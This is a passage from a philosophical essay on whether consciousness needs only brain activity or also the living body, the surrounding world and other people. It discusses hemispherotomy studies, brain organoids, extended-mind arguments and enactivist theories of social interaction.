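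One result supports the brain-based view more directly. People find it harder to see images that flash in time with their own heartbeat. According to the review *The Mind From Within*, this effect disappears in people with damage to the front of the insula, a region of cortex that receives signals from the organs, even though their hearts beat as before. Some people with heart failure also have a mechanical pump that moves blood in a continuous stream and leaves them with no detectable pulse, and they remain conscious. Their brains still get signals from the lungs and gut, so this shows only that experience does not depend on one organ's rhythm.

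### Damasio and Seth

The neuroscientists Antonio Damasio and Anil Seth both give the body a central role in consciousness, through how the brain tracks and regulates it. According to Damasio, a basic feeling of self arises as the nervous system continually maps the state of the body, using structures that also help to regulate it. In his 2021 book *Being You*, Seth argues that the brain infers the state of the body much as it infers the causes of light or sound, by making predictions and correcting them. In his view, emotions and moods are how these predictions feel. The predictions also help to control the body, since the brain acts to keep blood pressure and temperature close to the values it predicts.

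In a passage from *Descartes' Error* that Thompson and Cosmelli quote, Damasio suspects that a brain in a vat might have "some mind" if it received realistic imitations of the body's signals, though he doubts that anyone could match the signals well. He adds that by supplying these signals, the experimenters would have made a substitute body. The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro objected that this is confused, because a brain receiving exactly matched signals should have a *normal* mind, and if nobody can match them, the experiment is impossible.

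Thompson and Cosmelli defend Damasio by pointing out that identical input does not guarantee identical brain states, because the brain generates much of its own activity and tiny differences can grow into large ones. Thompson and Cosmelli are probably right that nobody could keep a brain in a vat in exactly the states it would have had in its body. But consciousness does not require those exact states. If a person had slept badly the night before, their brain would have gone through different states, and they would still have been conscious.

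Damasio's and Seth's theories fall between the two sides. They give a reason why consciousness might have evolved only in creatures that have to keep themselves alive, and why so much of experience is about how the body is doing. But the maps and predictions are in the brain, so a defender of the brain-based view could accept either theory almost entirely and add that the experience would continue if the same mapping or predicting went on without a body. The theories support the living-body claim only if brain activity can't count as regulation without a body present.

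### Half a brain, cut off

The closest thing to a real brain in a vat is a hemisphere that surgeons have disconnected. Some children have severe epilepsy that starts in one half of the brain and does not respond to drugs. In an operation called a hemispherotomy, surgeons cut that half's connections to the other half and to the thalamus and brainstem, but leave it in place with its blood supply. The children can often walk, talk and go to school using the other hemisphere. The disconnected one receives nothing from the senses (except sometimes smell) and cannot move anything.

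In 2020, Tim Bayne, Seth and Marcello Massimini asked whether such tissue might be an "island of awareness", a stream of consciousness that can neither affect the outside world nor be affected by it. Dreamers are only partly cut off, because a loud noise can wake them. According to the blog SelfAwarePatterns (2020), they considered disconnected hemispheres, brains kept alive outside the skull, and brain tissue grown in a laboratory.

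At first, brain scans made it seem possible that a disconnected hemisphere could be conscious. In *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020) scanned two boys about three years after the operation. Blood flow in the disconnected hemisphere was low, but its regions still fluctuated together in the usual networks. A program then compared each hemisphere with the brains of patients who were either minimally conscious or in a vegetative state. It gave the healthy hemisphere a higher probability of being minimally conscious than the disconnected one. This measure is crude, since one of the boys attended an ordinary high school and spoke three languages.

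Scientific American's *Can a severed brain remain conscious?* describes a later study that found the same networks in 26 people, up to 19 years after the operation. But these networks also persist in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, so they are weak evidence of experience.

Bayne, Seth and Massimini then took part in a study, *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025), which compared recordings of the brain's electrical activity in ten children before and after surgery. The surgery disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of the children and a large part of one in the other three. All were awake during the recordings, and the second recording took place between seven months and three years after the operation.

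After surgery, large slow waves, fewer than two a second, appeared over the disconnected cortex. The team also measured how steeply the strength of the signal falls as its frequency rises. This slope is steeper in deep sleep, under general anaesthesia and in the vegetative state than in ordinary wakefulness. It became steeper over the disconnected cortex in all ten children, and in nine of them it lay outside the range found in 44 healthy, awake children. On average it matched the deeper stages of sleep, while activity in the other hemisphere still resembled wakefulness.

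Colombo and colleagues conclude that consciousness in the disconnected cortex is probably absent or reduced. Their caution is justified, because slow waves don't always mean unconsciousness. Some people with a genetic condition called Angelman syndrome have strong slow waves while conscious, and in one large survey about 30% of people woken from the deepest sleep did not report a complete lack of experience. The waves in the disconnected cortex were also smaller and longer than in normal sleep, and the brief bursts that the thalamus produces in sleep were missing. Activity in the diseased hemisphere had been somewhat slow even before the operation. But the waves resemble a small, local type that, in sleep studies, tends to accompany reports of having experienced nothing.

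The best available evidence suggests that a large piece of human cortex, alive and well supplied with blood, is probably not conscious when it is cut off. But the surgeons separated the cortex from other parts of the brain as well as from the body, so this is not clear support for Thompson and Cosmelli. The healthy hemisphere also lost its connections to the other hemisphere, and its activity did not slow significantly. Colombo and colleagues therefore think that the slowing in the isolated cortex comes mainly from losing input from structures below the cortex, such as the thalamus and brainstem. Block already counts upper brainstem activity as part of what makes a person conscious at all, so he would expect this result.

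Thompson and Cosmelli can answer that these deep structures regulate the body and are so closely connected to it that treating them as purely neural makes no sense. That may be so, but the brainstem both regulates the body and keeps the cortex awake, and the operation cannot show which of these functions the cortex depends on. To separate them, researchers would have to keep the brainstem's connections to the cortex while removing its connections to the body, which would amount to putting the brain in a vat.

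### Tissue that never had a body

Brain organoids are clumps of human brain tissue, usually a few millimetres across, that researchers grow from stem cells. Most have no blood vessels, so cells in the middle tend to die as the clump grows.

In 2019, Cleber Trujillo, Alysson Muotri and colleagues reported that the electrical activity of their brain organoids became more complex over about ten months. A program trained on recordings from premature babies could estimate the organoids' age from this activity. This similarity to babies' brain activity does not show that organoids have experiences, because nobody knows when a developing baby becomes conscious and the program compared only certain features of the signals.

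In 2022, Omer Revah, Sergiu Paşca and colleagues transplanted human organoids into the brains of newborn rats. The rats' blood vessels grew into the tissue. Its neurons became much larger than those grown in a dish, and they responded when the researchers moved the rats' whiskers. A body clearly helps brain tissue to develop, and both sides accept this causal role.

Colombo and colleagues point out that a disconnected hemisphere, unlike an organoid, developed in a brain that had a body and a world. Someone who thinks experience requires a history of regulating a body could therefore accept that a disconnected hemisphere might be conscious but deny that an organoid could be.

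### What each side predicts

The brain-based view implies that isolated tissue would be conscious if its activity were of the right kind, not that such tissue is conscious. Thompson and Cosmelli hold that no kind of activity would be enough without an organism, or a substitute for one, that regulates itself. The two sides therefore agree about most existing tissue and disagree about cases that researchers have not yet produced.

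| Case | Brain-based view | Thompson and Cosmelli's view |
|---|---|---|
| A disconnected hemisphere with slow waves | Probably not conscious, because its activity is of the wrong kind | Not conscious, because it no longer takes part in regulating a body |
| A disconnected hemisphere that researchers restore to waking activity | Probably conscious | Not conscious |
| A whole brain with waking activity, on support that it does not regulate | Conscious | Not conscious, if such a brain is possible at all |
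| An organoid with activity like that of a conscious brain | Conscious | Not conscious |

Bayne told Scientific American that he is tempted by the idea that a brain could in principle be a complete island of awareness. He also sees the force of the opposite view, that consciousness evolved to let moving creatures deal with their surroundings and so may be deeply tied to sensory input and action.

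Finding waking activity in a disconnected hemisphere would not settle whether it is conscious. Researchers treat such activity as a sign of consciousness because it accompanies consciousness in people who have bodies and can report their experiences. Thompson and Cosmelli could say that without a body the same activity means nothing, like the movements of their isolated stomach. Better evidence would come from someone whose brain was temporarily disconnected and who could later describe the interval, as Scott Smith described his hour under curare. But surgeons cannot rejoin the nerve fibres they cut in a hemispherotomy, so nobody can ask a patient what, if anything, the disconnected half experienced.

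## Do the body and the world cause experience or form part of it?

Philosophers have mostly argued about people whose brains still have all their usual connections. In 1998 Clark and David Chalmers argued that a person's mind can include objects outside the body, but both doubt that consciousness can extend in the same way.

### A belief in a notebook

Clark and Chalmers' main example is about two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in the notebook where he writes whatever he needs to know, and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because the entry in his notebook guides him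 as Inga's memory guides her. He always carries the notebook, can consult it easily and trusts what he finds there.

Noë and Thompson thought that anyone who accepts this kind of view must also accept that the brain is not sufficient for consciousness. Clark disagrees, because Inga's belief is not a conscious state. She has it even when asleep. Having it means having the information ready for use, whether in her head or in her handbag. An experience happens at a particular time, so the question is what else must be happening for it to occur. When Otto opens the notebook, he sees the ink and thinks of 53rd Street. Nothing in the example suggests that the notebook contributes more to this experience than reflecting light into his eyes.

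Two people with identical brains could have different beliefs because their notebooks contain different addresses. In 2008 Chalmers looked for a similar case to show that consciousness extends too, in which two people are identical on the inside but have different experiences. He could not construct a convincing one. Vold (2015), in *The Parity Argument for Extended Consciousness*, suggests a pair of short-sighted twins, one of whom has just put on her glasses and sees the world sharply while her sister sees it blurred. But the glasses change the light reaching the first twin's retinas, and by the time she sees clearly, her brain is no longer in the same state as her sister's.

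### The entanglement argument

Clark rejects most arguments for extended consciousness but considers one of them promising. Hurley, Noë, and Thompson with several colleagues have put forward versions of it. It goes roughly like this:

1. While a person perceives and acts, the brain, the body and the surroundings continually change one another, in feedback so dense that nobody can separate one part's contribution from the rest.
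2. Some experiences require brain activity to change over time in one particular way.
3. In nature, only that feedback can make brain activity change in that way.
4. So the parts of the body and surroundings that take part in the feedback are part of the machinery of those experiences.

Hurley supported the argument with a 1998 thought experiment, which Facchin and Negro simplify in *Predictive processing and extended consciousness*. A woman stands in a white room with a black ball on her right. Her double stands in a similar room with the ball on her left, but wears lenses that swap left and right, so the ball appears to be on her right. While both stand still, their brains and their experiences could be the same. Then both reach out to the right. The woman touches the ball and her double touches nothing. To make their experiences match again, someone would have to take off the double's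 lenses and move her ball to the right. Hurley concludes that the experience depends on the surroundings in the same sense as it depends on the brain.

But the two brains also stop matching the moment one hand meets the ball and the other does not. The example shows that two people who act will stay in the same brain states only if their surroundings match. It doesn't describe two people with the same brain activity and different experiences, which the brain-based view rules out.

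The step to the conclusion is also weak, because even if only a certain kind of feedback can produce a pattern of brain activity, the feedback might merely cause the pattern. Clark thinks the two sides reach a stalemate here, because neither can assume an answer.

Facchin and Negro show that Hurley's argument would count too many things as part of the machinery of experience. Suppose the rooms are identical except that the double's has no oxygen. The woman plays with the ball while her double chokes, and supplying oxygen would make their experiences match. By Hurley's reasoning, the oxygen in the room is part of the machinery of the woman's experience of playing with a ball. The same goes for the paint on the walls and the colour of the light bulbs. Facchin and Negro call this problem "phenomenal bloat". An enactive theorist could accept the result, but then "part of the machinery" would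 mean little more than "makes a difference", and defenders of the brain-based view have always agreed that oxygen makes a difference.

### Is the body too slow?

Clark tries to break the stalemate by considering speed. He draws on the philosopher and neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith, who pointed out that bodies have mass and so slow down the signals that pass from the brain to the world. The body therefore acts as a low-pass filter, which lets slow changes through and weakens fast ones, as a wall muffles the treble of music from the next room more than the bass. Signals between brain areas don't pass through this filter.

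Suppose that experience requires separate groups of neurons to fire within a few thousandths of a second of each other, perhaps so that the brain can combine an object's colour and shape. A signal that went out through the muscles and came back through the senses would be too spread out in time to take part in this synchrony. It could still provide input to the fast process, but then it would be a cause of the experience and not part of it.

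The simplest kind of low-pass filter, called first-order, passes this fraction of a signal's amplitude:

G = 1 / √(1 + (f / f_c)²)

Here f is the signal's frequency and f_c is the filter's cut-off, the frequency at which about 71% of the amplitude gets through. An illustrative cut-off is 5 cycles a second (5 Hz), roughly the rate at which most people can tap a finger. Gamma, the brain rhythm that researchers have most often linked with combining features, has a typical frequency of 40 Hz. For a 40 Hz signal, f / f_c is 8, so G = 1 / √65, or about 12%.

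| Frequency of the signal | Amplitude that gets through |
|---|---|
| 1 Hz | 98% |
| 5 Hz | 71% |
| 10 Hz | 45% |
| 40 Hz | 12% |

The 40 Hz signal also comes out about 6 milliseconds late, nearly a quarter of a cycle. If the return path filtered it equally heavily, only about 1.5% of the original amplitude would be left. Real muscle weakens fast signals more sharply than this formula predicts.

Muscles filter out fast signals, but some senses do not. People can locate a sound from differences of around a hundred-thousandth of a second between their two ears, and they can feel vibrations of several hundred cycles a second on their fingertips. The world can therefore send the brain fast signals, but the brain cannot act on the world at the same speed. That is enough for Clark's case, because the entanglement argument relies on influence in both directions.

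Clark presents the need for such precise timing as a bet on what neuroscience would find. In 1990, Francis Crick and Christof Koch had proposed that synchronised firing at around 40 Hz was the basis of visual awareness, and in 2003 the neuroscientist Wolf Singer reviewed evidence that distant neurons could synchronise to within thousandths of a second. But the results were already mixed in 2009. Clark cites two studies to support the idea that synchrony accompanies attention, but both had found that synchrony did not combine features. Victor Lamme and Henk Spekreijse reported in 1998 that neurons in monkeys' visual cortex were no more synchronised when responding to parts of the same figure than when responding to a figure and its background. Alexander Thiele and Gene Stoner reported in 2003 that synchrony in area MT did not depend on whether two moving patterns looked like one.

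Since then, the evidence has mostly gone against the bet. The best result in its favour came in 2007, when Lucia Melloni, Singer and colleagues found that words people saw produced brief gamma synchrony between distant parts of the brain, while words hidden by masking did not. In 2010, however, Supratim Ray and John Maunsell showed that the frequency of gamma in monkeys' visual cortex depends on the contrast of the image. Neighbouring groups of neurons responding to different parts of one object can therefore oscillate at different frequencies, which makes it hard for them to synchronise. In 2015, Dora Hermes and colleagues recorded from electrodes in human visual cortex and found strong gamma rhythms when people looked at striped patterns but none for many other images, which they saw perfectly well. The Cogitate experiment also failed to find the lasting gamma synchrony that integrated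 information theory predicted.

Clark's argument would be safer if it didn't rely on gamma. People usually take about a fifth of a second to move their eyes to something new, and visual areas can exchange signals several times in that period. People can see a picture that appears for only a twentieth of a second, which is gone before their eyes can move. So at least one kind of visual experience needs no feedback through the muscles while the picture is there. Longer looks could be different, but the enactive theorist would have to explain why seeing works differently when the picture stays on the screen.

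Even if experience does need very fast coordination, something slow could also be part of its machinery. Clark accepts a similar point about thinking. He believes that people sometimes reason partly by gesturing, and that slow hand movements can be part of the reasoning along with fast brain activity. Vold compares the mind to a wristwatch, whose spring, gears and hands work together at different speeds. The brain has slow processes too. Cells in the upper brainstem release chemicals whose effects last for seconds, and Block thinks activity there is plausibly part of what being conscious is. To exclude the body because it is slow, Clark would need to show that experience consists in the fast coordination alone, and the evidence about synchrony gives little support for that.

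### How much information, and how directly?

Chalmers had suggested a related reason in 2008. Perhaps consciousness requires access to a very large amount of information each second, more than people's connection to their surroundings can provide.

Vold considers three readings of this claim and rejects them all. The first is that only neurons can process information fast enough, but computers already process it faster. The second is that nothing outside the brain can supply neurons with information fast enough, but ordinary vision does, since people see changes in the world more or less as they happen. The third is about how direct the connection is, and Vold replies that a person's eyes have no more direct access to the world than a pair of glasses in front of them.

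Vold also thinks the suggestion would threaten Clark and Chalmers's views about the unconscious mind. A skilled driver makes rapid adjustments without being aware of them, so unconscious processing may need speed and bandwidth as much as conscious processing does. Clark can reply that Otto's belief about the museum is not a process and can stay in a notebook for years. This defends the claim about Otto's belief, but not the claim that people sometimes do unconscious thinking partly with objects.

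Chalmers, in *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness*, agrees with Vold about bandwidth. Light carries an enormous amount of information to the eye, and most of the reduction happens after it arrives. In 2006, Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated that a human retina still sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. Chalmers's concession doesn't affect Clark's argument about the slow body, though, because a channel can have high bandwidth and still take a long time to deliver anything. A lorry full of hard drives has a very high bandwidth, but it can't provide an answer within a second.

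Chalmers now proposes that consciousness requires information to be *directly* available for controlling what a person does, says and thinks. Information in a tomato has to pass through the eye and the visual cortex to reach the parts of the brain that control behaviour, so it is less directly available than information already in the visual cortex. Otto's belief, by contrast, only has to be available to his consciousness, which can then use it to control what he does, and he can bring it into consciousness by reading. An experience that had to reach control through perception would depend on another experience. So Chalmers thinks perception and action mark the boundary of consciousness, even if the rest of the mind extends past them. He makes an exception for hardware wired straight into the brain, because information there would not have to pass through the senses.

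Vold's example of the glasses no longer helps, because it compares two ways of getting information from the world. Chalmers is comparing information in the brain with information in the world, and a person has to perceive only the information in the world.

This seems to me a better explanation than bandwidth, but it depends on a disputed theory of consciousness. Supporters of Lamme's recurrent processing theory, who think the visual cortex can produce an experience by itself, could doubt that availability for control determines whether a state is conscious. "Direct" is also vague. Signals from the visual cortex pass through many neurons before they affect speech, and Chalmers doesn't say how many stages would be too many. He admits his proposal is not conclusive and offers it mainly as an explanation for people who already doubt that consciousness extends.

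It also applies only to the parts of the system that carry information about what a person experiences. The brainstem and the heart carry no information about the tomato, so Thompson and Cosmelli could accept everything Chalmers says about seeing the tomato and still argue that being conscious at all involves the living body.

### Persons, practices and time

One defense of enactivism came from the philosopher Dave Ward, who replied in 2012 that Clark had misunderstood what kind of claim it makes. Clark took enactive theorists to be guessing that the mechanisms of experience happen to include parts of the environment. Ward thinks their claim starts with the whole person, for whom perceiving is a way of dealing with the surroundings. On this view, perceiving naturally involves the things perceived, just as a conversation involves more than one speaker. But someone who sees a tomato and someone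 who hallucinates one might have the same experience, and calling only the first case "perceiving" doesn't show whether the tomato was part of what made the experience occur.

In *Do Sensorimotor Dynamics Extend the Conscious Mind?* (2014), Pepper argues that Clark cannot consistently accept extended minds and reject extended consciousness. Kiverstein and Farina had also argued from Clark's own commitments. Such arguments can show that two of a person's views conflict, but not which one is false. If Pepper is right, Clark could give up the claim that Otto's notebook is part of his mind and still hold that consciousness is in the head.

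The most ambitious defence, Kirchhoff and Kiverstein's *Attuning to the World* (2020), starts from culture shock. The writer Eva Hoffman emigrated from Poland to Vancouver with her family at 13. A few nights after arriving, she woke from a dream feeling that she no longer understood what was in front of her and did not really exist. Most people feel at home in their surroundings most of the time and hardly notice it. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein call this feeling of being at home "phenomenal attunement" and think the cultural practices around a person are part of its machinery.

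They measure the lack of attunement as a divergence between what a person expects, P\*, and what people around them actually do, P_o:

D(P\* ‖ P_o) = Σ P\*(x) log₂ (P\*(x) / P_o(x))

The sum includes a term for each possible outcome. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a newcomer expects nine greetings in ten to be handshakes and the rest nods, but in the new country only three in ten are handshakes. The divergence is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.7), or about 1.15 bits. If she learns to expect four handshakes in ten, the divergence falls to about 0.03 bits, and it would be zero if her expectations were exactly right.

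If the feeling *is* this divergence, as Kirchhoff and Kiverstein say, it cannot consist only of something in Eva's head, because a divergence is a relation between two things. But a newcomer who mistakes polite embarrassment for warmth will feel at home even though her expectations are badly wrong. The feeling seems to depend on the mismatch a person notices, and her brain could do the noticing.

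Kirchhoff and Kiverstein also object to the usual idea of constitution, on which the parts of a thing make it up at a single instant. This idea works for a statue but not for a process, which doesn't exist at an instant. Even water gets its familiar properties from molecules that constantly form groups and break apart. They think that past and present practices can both be constituents of an experience, because the experience is one stage in a longer process. They think this applies to dreams too, since dreaming reuses what the brain does in waking life and so depends on the person's past dealings with the world.

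It is reasonable to say that experience takes time, but this doesn't show that any part of it lies outside the head. Clark had already allowed that an experience may need a sequence of brain activity, all of which can happen inside the head. The view also makes it hard to say what is *not* part of an experience. If past practices are constituents of experience, then the lessons in which someone learned to read might be part of their experience every time they read a word.

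Kirchhoff and Kiverstein reply that people never finish taking in their culture, because practices keep changing slightly and other people keep correcting anyone who gets them wrong. They reject the picture of the mind as Pac-Man, swallowing facts about the environment until it no longer needs the environment. Facchin and Negro answer that a weightlifter has to keep training with barbells to stay strong, but her strength is in her muscles. That seems right to me, because needing the environment to maintain a skill doesn't mean that part of the skill is in the environment.

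Facchin and Negro also disagree with Kirchhoff and Kiverstein's use of an experiment in a 2019 book. Greek has separate everyday words for light blue and dark blue. In 2009, Guillaume Thierry and colleagues asked Greek and English speakers to press a button whenever a circle appeared in a series of squares. Changes between the two blues, which did not matter to the task, affected the early visual responses of the Greek speakers more than those of the English speakers. This is good evidence that a language can influence how the brain processes colour. But Facchin and Negro point out that the shapes appeared every 0.8 seconds whatever the participants did, so there was no feedback between the participants and their surroundings.

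In *The Markov Blanketed Mind*, Kirchhoff and Kiverstein define the mind's boundary as a Markov blanket, a statistical boundary between a system and its surroundings through which the two influence each other. They think this boundary can shift to take in things a person uses, so it need not always lie at perception and action, where Chalmers puts the boundary of consciousness but not of the whole mind. Facchin and Negro object that two people who interact tend to synchronize, so a single boundary should form around them both. An interviewer and a job applicant would then be part of the physical basis of each other's experience. Facchin and Negro think this conflicts with Kirchhoff and Kiverstein's requirement that a conscious system have a model of the world covering long stretches of time, which a pair of people who meet once for half an hour does not seem to have. They don't treat the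 idea of a shared basis as absurd in itself.

Kirchhoff and Kiverstein, in *Commentary on "Predictive Processing and Extended Consciousness"*, maintain that none of these criticisms damages their case. More recently, *Reflective analysis on empirical theories in consciousness* (2025) has drawn on the philosopher Edmund Husserl to argue that people always perceive the world through a body they feel as their own, and that moving and sensing are two sides of one activity, even when they see a red apple. This is plausible as a description of experience, but, as the toothache felt in the tooth already showed, how things seem to the perceiver is no guide to where the machinery of experience is.

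### Can an experiment tell a cause from a constituent?

The philosopher Carl Craver described a test, based on what biologists do, for whether something is part of a mechanism. Researchers change the suspected part and see whether the whole process changes, then change the process and see whether the part changes. If both change, that is good evidence that the suspected part belongs to the mechanism. For example, damage to area MT disrupts the experience of motion, and showing someone a moving pattern changes the activity in MT. In 2012 David Kaplan proposed using this test to find the boundaries of the mind.

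Kirchhoff and Kiverstein use a one-way version, in which something in the environment counts as a constituent if changing it would change the divergence between expectation and practice, and with it how the person feels. They suggest that taking Eva to a Polish neighbourhood in Vancouver would ease her culture shock. It probably would, but so would many other causes. Facchin and Negro point out that changing almost anything a person perceives would alter the divergence, even if the person were sitting still.

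The two-way test gives a better result for a tomato, which fails it. Replacing the tomato with a lemon changes what a person sees, but the tomato stays the same if the person falls asleep or takes a drug that alters how colours look. Eye movements pass, since stopping them changes what people can see, and in binocular rivalry the eyes may start to follow a different pattern when the experience switches.

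The heart may both affect experience and be affected by it. Fear makes the heart beat faster, and in 2023 Brian Hsueh, Karl Deisseroth and colleagues found that a faster heartbeat can also increase anxious behaviour. When they used light to speed up the hearts of mice, the mice behaved more anxiously, though only in risky situations. The effect was weaker when the researchers suppressed activity in the insula, the brain region that receives signals from the organs. The experiment measured behaviour rather than experience, but it is much better evidence that the heart affects experience than a correlation with heartbeats would be. A defender of the brain-based view would stress the insula result, which suggests that the heart influences anxiety through the brain.

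However, the test also passes things that are clearly just causes. When someone feels cold and turns up the heating, the feeling changes the heater and the heater changes the feeling. Any feedback loop will do this, and the entanglement argument is entirely about feedback loops. Kirchhoff accepts this consequence in *From mutual manipulation to cognitive extension*, arguing that continuous causation in both directions is a form of constitution in systems of this kind. But defenders of the brain-based view deny this, so the test cannot settle the dispute. Craver's original version doesn't settle it either, because he applied it to things already inside the system he was studying, such as cells in a brain. Using it on a heater or a hand requires first deciding where the system ends.

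Changing "the whole" is also difficult, because nobody can alter an experience without altering something physical. A new picture changes the light reaching a person's eyes, and a drug changes their brain chemistry. Either change could affect the suspected part directly, without the experience playing any role.

A more informative experiment would keep the brain activity the same and change everything else. If the experience stayed the same, the body and the world would be causes of it, not parts of it. If the experience changed, that would be strong evidence against the brain-based view. Nobody can do this with a human brain, but researchers have taken a small step towards it with mice. In 2019, James Marshel, Karl Deisseroth and colleagues trained mice to respond differently to stripes at different angles, then used light to switch on selected neurons that normally responded to one of the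 angles. When enough of these neurons were active, the mice made the matching choice, and the activity that spread through the visual cortex resembled what real stripes produced.

This result is slight evidence against the claim that only feedback with the world can produce the right pattern of brain activity, at least for something as simple as stripes. It doesn't show that the neurons alone were enough for an experience, because the mice were awake, had their bodies, and had already learned the task by looking. Producing the taste of wine this way would mean controlling far more neurons for several seconds. When the surroundings include another person, researchers can easily run a cruder version of the experiment by replacing the live person with a recording.

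## How could consciousness depend on other people?

Replacing a live person with a recording is a useful test only if the live person contributes something that a recording cannot. Other people could matter to someone's consciousness in at least four ways:

- Development: people may need others in order to develop the kind of consciousness that adults have.
- Content: others may affect what people are conscious of.
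- Awareness of another person: when two people are aware of each other, the interaction between them may be part of the experience.
- Being conscious at all: perhaps nobody could have any experience without other people.

Defenders of the brain-based view can accept the claims about development and content, because experience can have causes outside the brain. The other two claims are harder for them to accept, because they might imply that part of consciousness is outside the head.

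### Meeting other people

These claims draw much of their inspiration from phenomenology, the philosophical tradition that describes experience from the point of view of the person who has it. One of its central terms is comportment, the way a person engages with things and other people in a situation. Someone hammering a nail comports themselves towards the hammer, usually without thinking about it.

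Martin Heidegger argued in *Being and Time* (1927) that people meet each other as fellow participants in what they are doing. Someone who walks around the edge of a field treats it as somebody's field, and sees a boat moored at the shore as somebody's boat. Other people belong to the situation even when none of them is in sight. Heidegger thought it was a mistake to ask how an isolated mind gets to know about other minds, because nobody starts out as an isolated mind.

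In *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945), Maurice Merleau-Ponty held that people see the anger in an angry gesture rather than inferring a hidden feeling from it. When he playfully took a fifteen-month-old baby's finger between his teeth and pretended to bite it, the baby opened its mouth. The baby had hardly seen its own face in a mirror, and its teeth looked nothing like his. Merleau-Ponty concluded that the baby had not reasoned by analogy from its own face to his, and that biting already had a meaning for it that applied to both their bodies.

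In *The extended body*, Froese and Fuchs (2012) use this tradition to criticise the usual view in psychology that other minds are hidden and an observer has to work out what is in them. Some psychologists think people do this by applying general knowledge about how minds work, and others think they do it by imagining themselves in the other person's place.

Overgaard and Michael (2015), in *The Interactive Turn in Social Cognition Research*, defend the psychologists. If you meet a friend who has just suffered an injustice, and her face is flushed and frowning, you may simply see that she is angry, but seeing this could itself depend on unconscious inference or simulation. Overgaard and Michael also point out that people often try to work each other out, for example on a first date.

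Phenomenologists are probably right that people rarely experience each other as bodies with hidden minds. As with the toothache, though, that does not show what mechanism produces the experience.

### Can a brain be conscious?

In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker give a quicker argument against the brain-based view. They start from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that only living human beings, and things that behave like them, can sensibly be said to see, be blind, or be conscious or unconscious. People learn the word "conscious" by applying it to someone who wakes up, looks around and answers questions. A brain does none of these things. Bennett and Hacker conclude that "the brain is conscious" is senseless rather than false, like saying that an aeroplane's engine flies. They call this mistake the mereological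 fallacy, which means applying to a part a word that applies only to the whole.

The philosopher John Searle replied that they had confused the evidence for an experience with the experience. People judge whether someone is in pain by how that person behaves, but the pain is not the behaviour. The rules for using a word do not settle what the thing it names consists of. People used the word "lightning" correctly for centuries without knowing that lightning is an electrical discharge.

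Defenders of the brain-based view can also accept that the person, not the brain, sees a tomato, and still say that the person's brain activity is sufficient for the experience. If Bennett and Hacker were right, it would also make no sense to ask whether a surgically disconnected hemisphere is conscious. But Colombo and colleagues asked this question, knew what evidence would bear on it, and found some of that evidence.

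Di Paolo and De Jaegher (2012), in *The interactive brain hypothesis*, similarly distinguish what a whole agent does from the mechanisms behind it. They give the example that winning a car race is not the same as having a powerful engine. A car can have a powerful engine on an empty road, but it cannot win a race without competitors. If the interaction claim is true, some part of experience must require other people in the way that winning requires competitors.

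### Making sense together

Hanne De Jaegher and Ezequiel Di Paolo have developed the best-known theory of this kind. They start from the enactive idea of sense-making, which holds that things matter to living creatures from the start, because some help them stay alive and others don't. Creatures don't first take in neutral information and then evaluate it. What a thing means also depends on the creature's body. For example, a sponge is soft to a hand that squeezes it but solid ground to an ant.

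*Participatory Sense-Making* (De Jaegher and Di Paolo, 2007) applies the idea to social interaction, which it defines as a process in which two or more agents each adjust how they affect one another, so that the encounter acquires a pattern of its own while the agents remain independent. People who warm each other by standing close together at a bus stop are not interacting in this sense, because they are not adjusting how they affect one another. Moving another person around a dance floor like a doll would not count either.

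Their main example is two people who meet in a narrow corridor. Both step to the same side, then both step back, and they block each other again. Each matching step leaves them face to face and makes another more likely. The encounter continues although both are trying to end it, until one of them does something different, such as inviting the other to go first.

De Jaegher and Di Paolo illustrate how interaction changes meaning with a recorded conversation over a video link with a short delay. One speaker praises a presentation, hears a pause, and adds a remark that weakens the praise. The other speaker then gives a lukewarm reply. The pause may have come from the delay, and the second speaker may have liked the presentation at first. De Jaegher and Di Paolo call this participatory sense-making. People coordinate what they do, which changes how each of them understands things and can create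 meanings neither could have created alone.

This supports the content claim well, since the speakers probably ended up thinking and feeling differently about the presentation, but it supports nothing stronger. Each speaker reacted to what they heard, and a defender of the brain-based view can say that the delay changed the sound reaching their ears. Nobody intended the outcome, but that doesn't show that any part of the mechanism of either person's experience was located between them. The more recent *Now is the time* (Monnier, Adel and Dumas, 2025) describes lived experience as "co-shaped" by relations with other people, which could mean either that those relations cause it or that they are part of it.

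In *Joint attention, joint action, and participatory sense making*, Gallagher distinguishes understanding another person from making sense of the world with them. The theory tends to treat these as one. He imagines standing in a field with a friend while cattle run towards them. She grabs his arm and yells, and they both run. He understands her action, and together they make sense of what the cattle are doing. Neither is the same as having an experience, although both may affect what he experiences.

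### Context, condition or part

De Jaegher and colleagues (2010) tried to make the claim more precise by defining three roles that interaction might play. The table applies their definitions to having a conversation and to solving a jigsaw puzzle, an example from Di Paolo and De Jaegher.

| Role | Definition | Jigsaw puzzle | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual | Changing it changes the result | The lighting | Noise in the room |
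| Enabling | The thing could not happen without it | Being able to tell shapes and colours apart | A shared language |
| Constitutive | It is part of the process that produces the thing, while the thing is happening | Fitting the pieces together | Taking turns to speak |

The definition of the constitutive role is too broad, because it would make even a television transmitter a constituent of a live picture. Overgaard and Michael report that the 2010 paper adds that all the constitutive elements together are the phenomenon itself. But we can't apply that to experience without already knowing which things are parts of it and which are only causes.

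Herschbach objects in *On the role of social interaction in social cognition* that the definitions do not clearly separate the roles. Schönherr (2016), in *What's so Special About Interaction in Social Cognition?*, rejects the claim that interaction is constitutive, and also denies that people use different mechanisms to understand someone they are talking to and someone they are watching.

Abramova, Slors and van Rooij (2017), in *Enactive Mechanistic Explanation of Social Cognition*, present Herschbach's objection as a dilemma. If the claim is that an interaction between two people is part of one person's thinking, it treats something larger than a person as part of that person. If the claim is only that the two people affect each other, it mistakes a cause of that thinking for a part of it. Abramova and colleagues reply that enactive theorists want to explain what the pair does, not what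 goes on in one of the two people.

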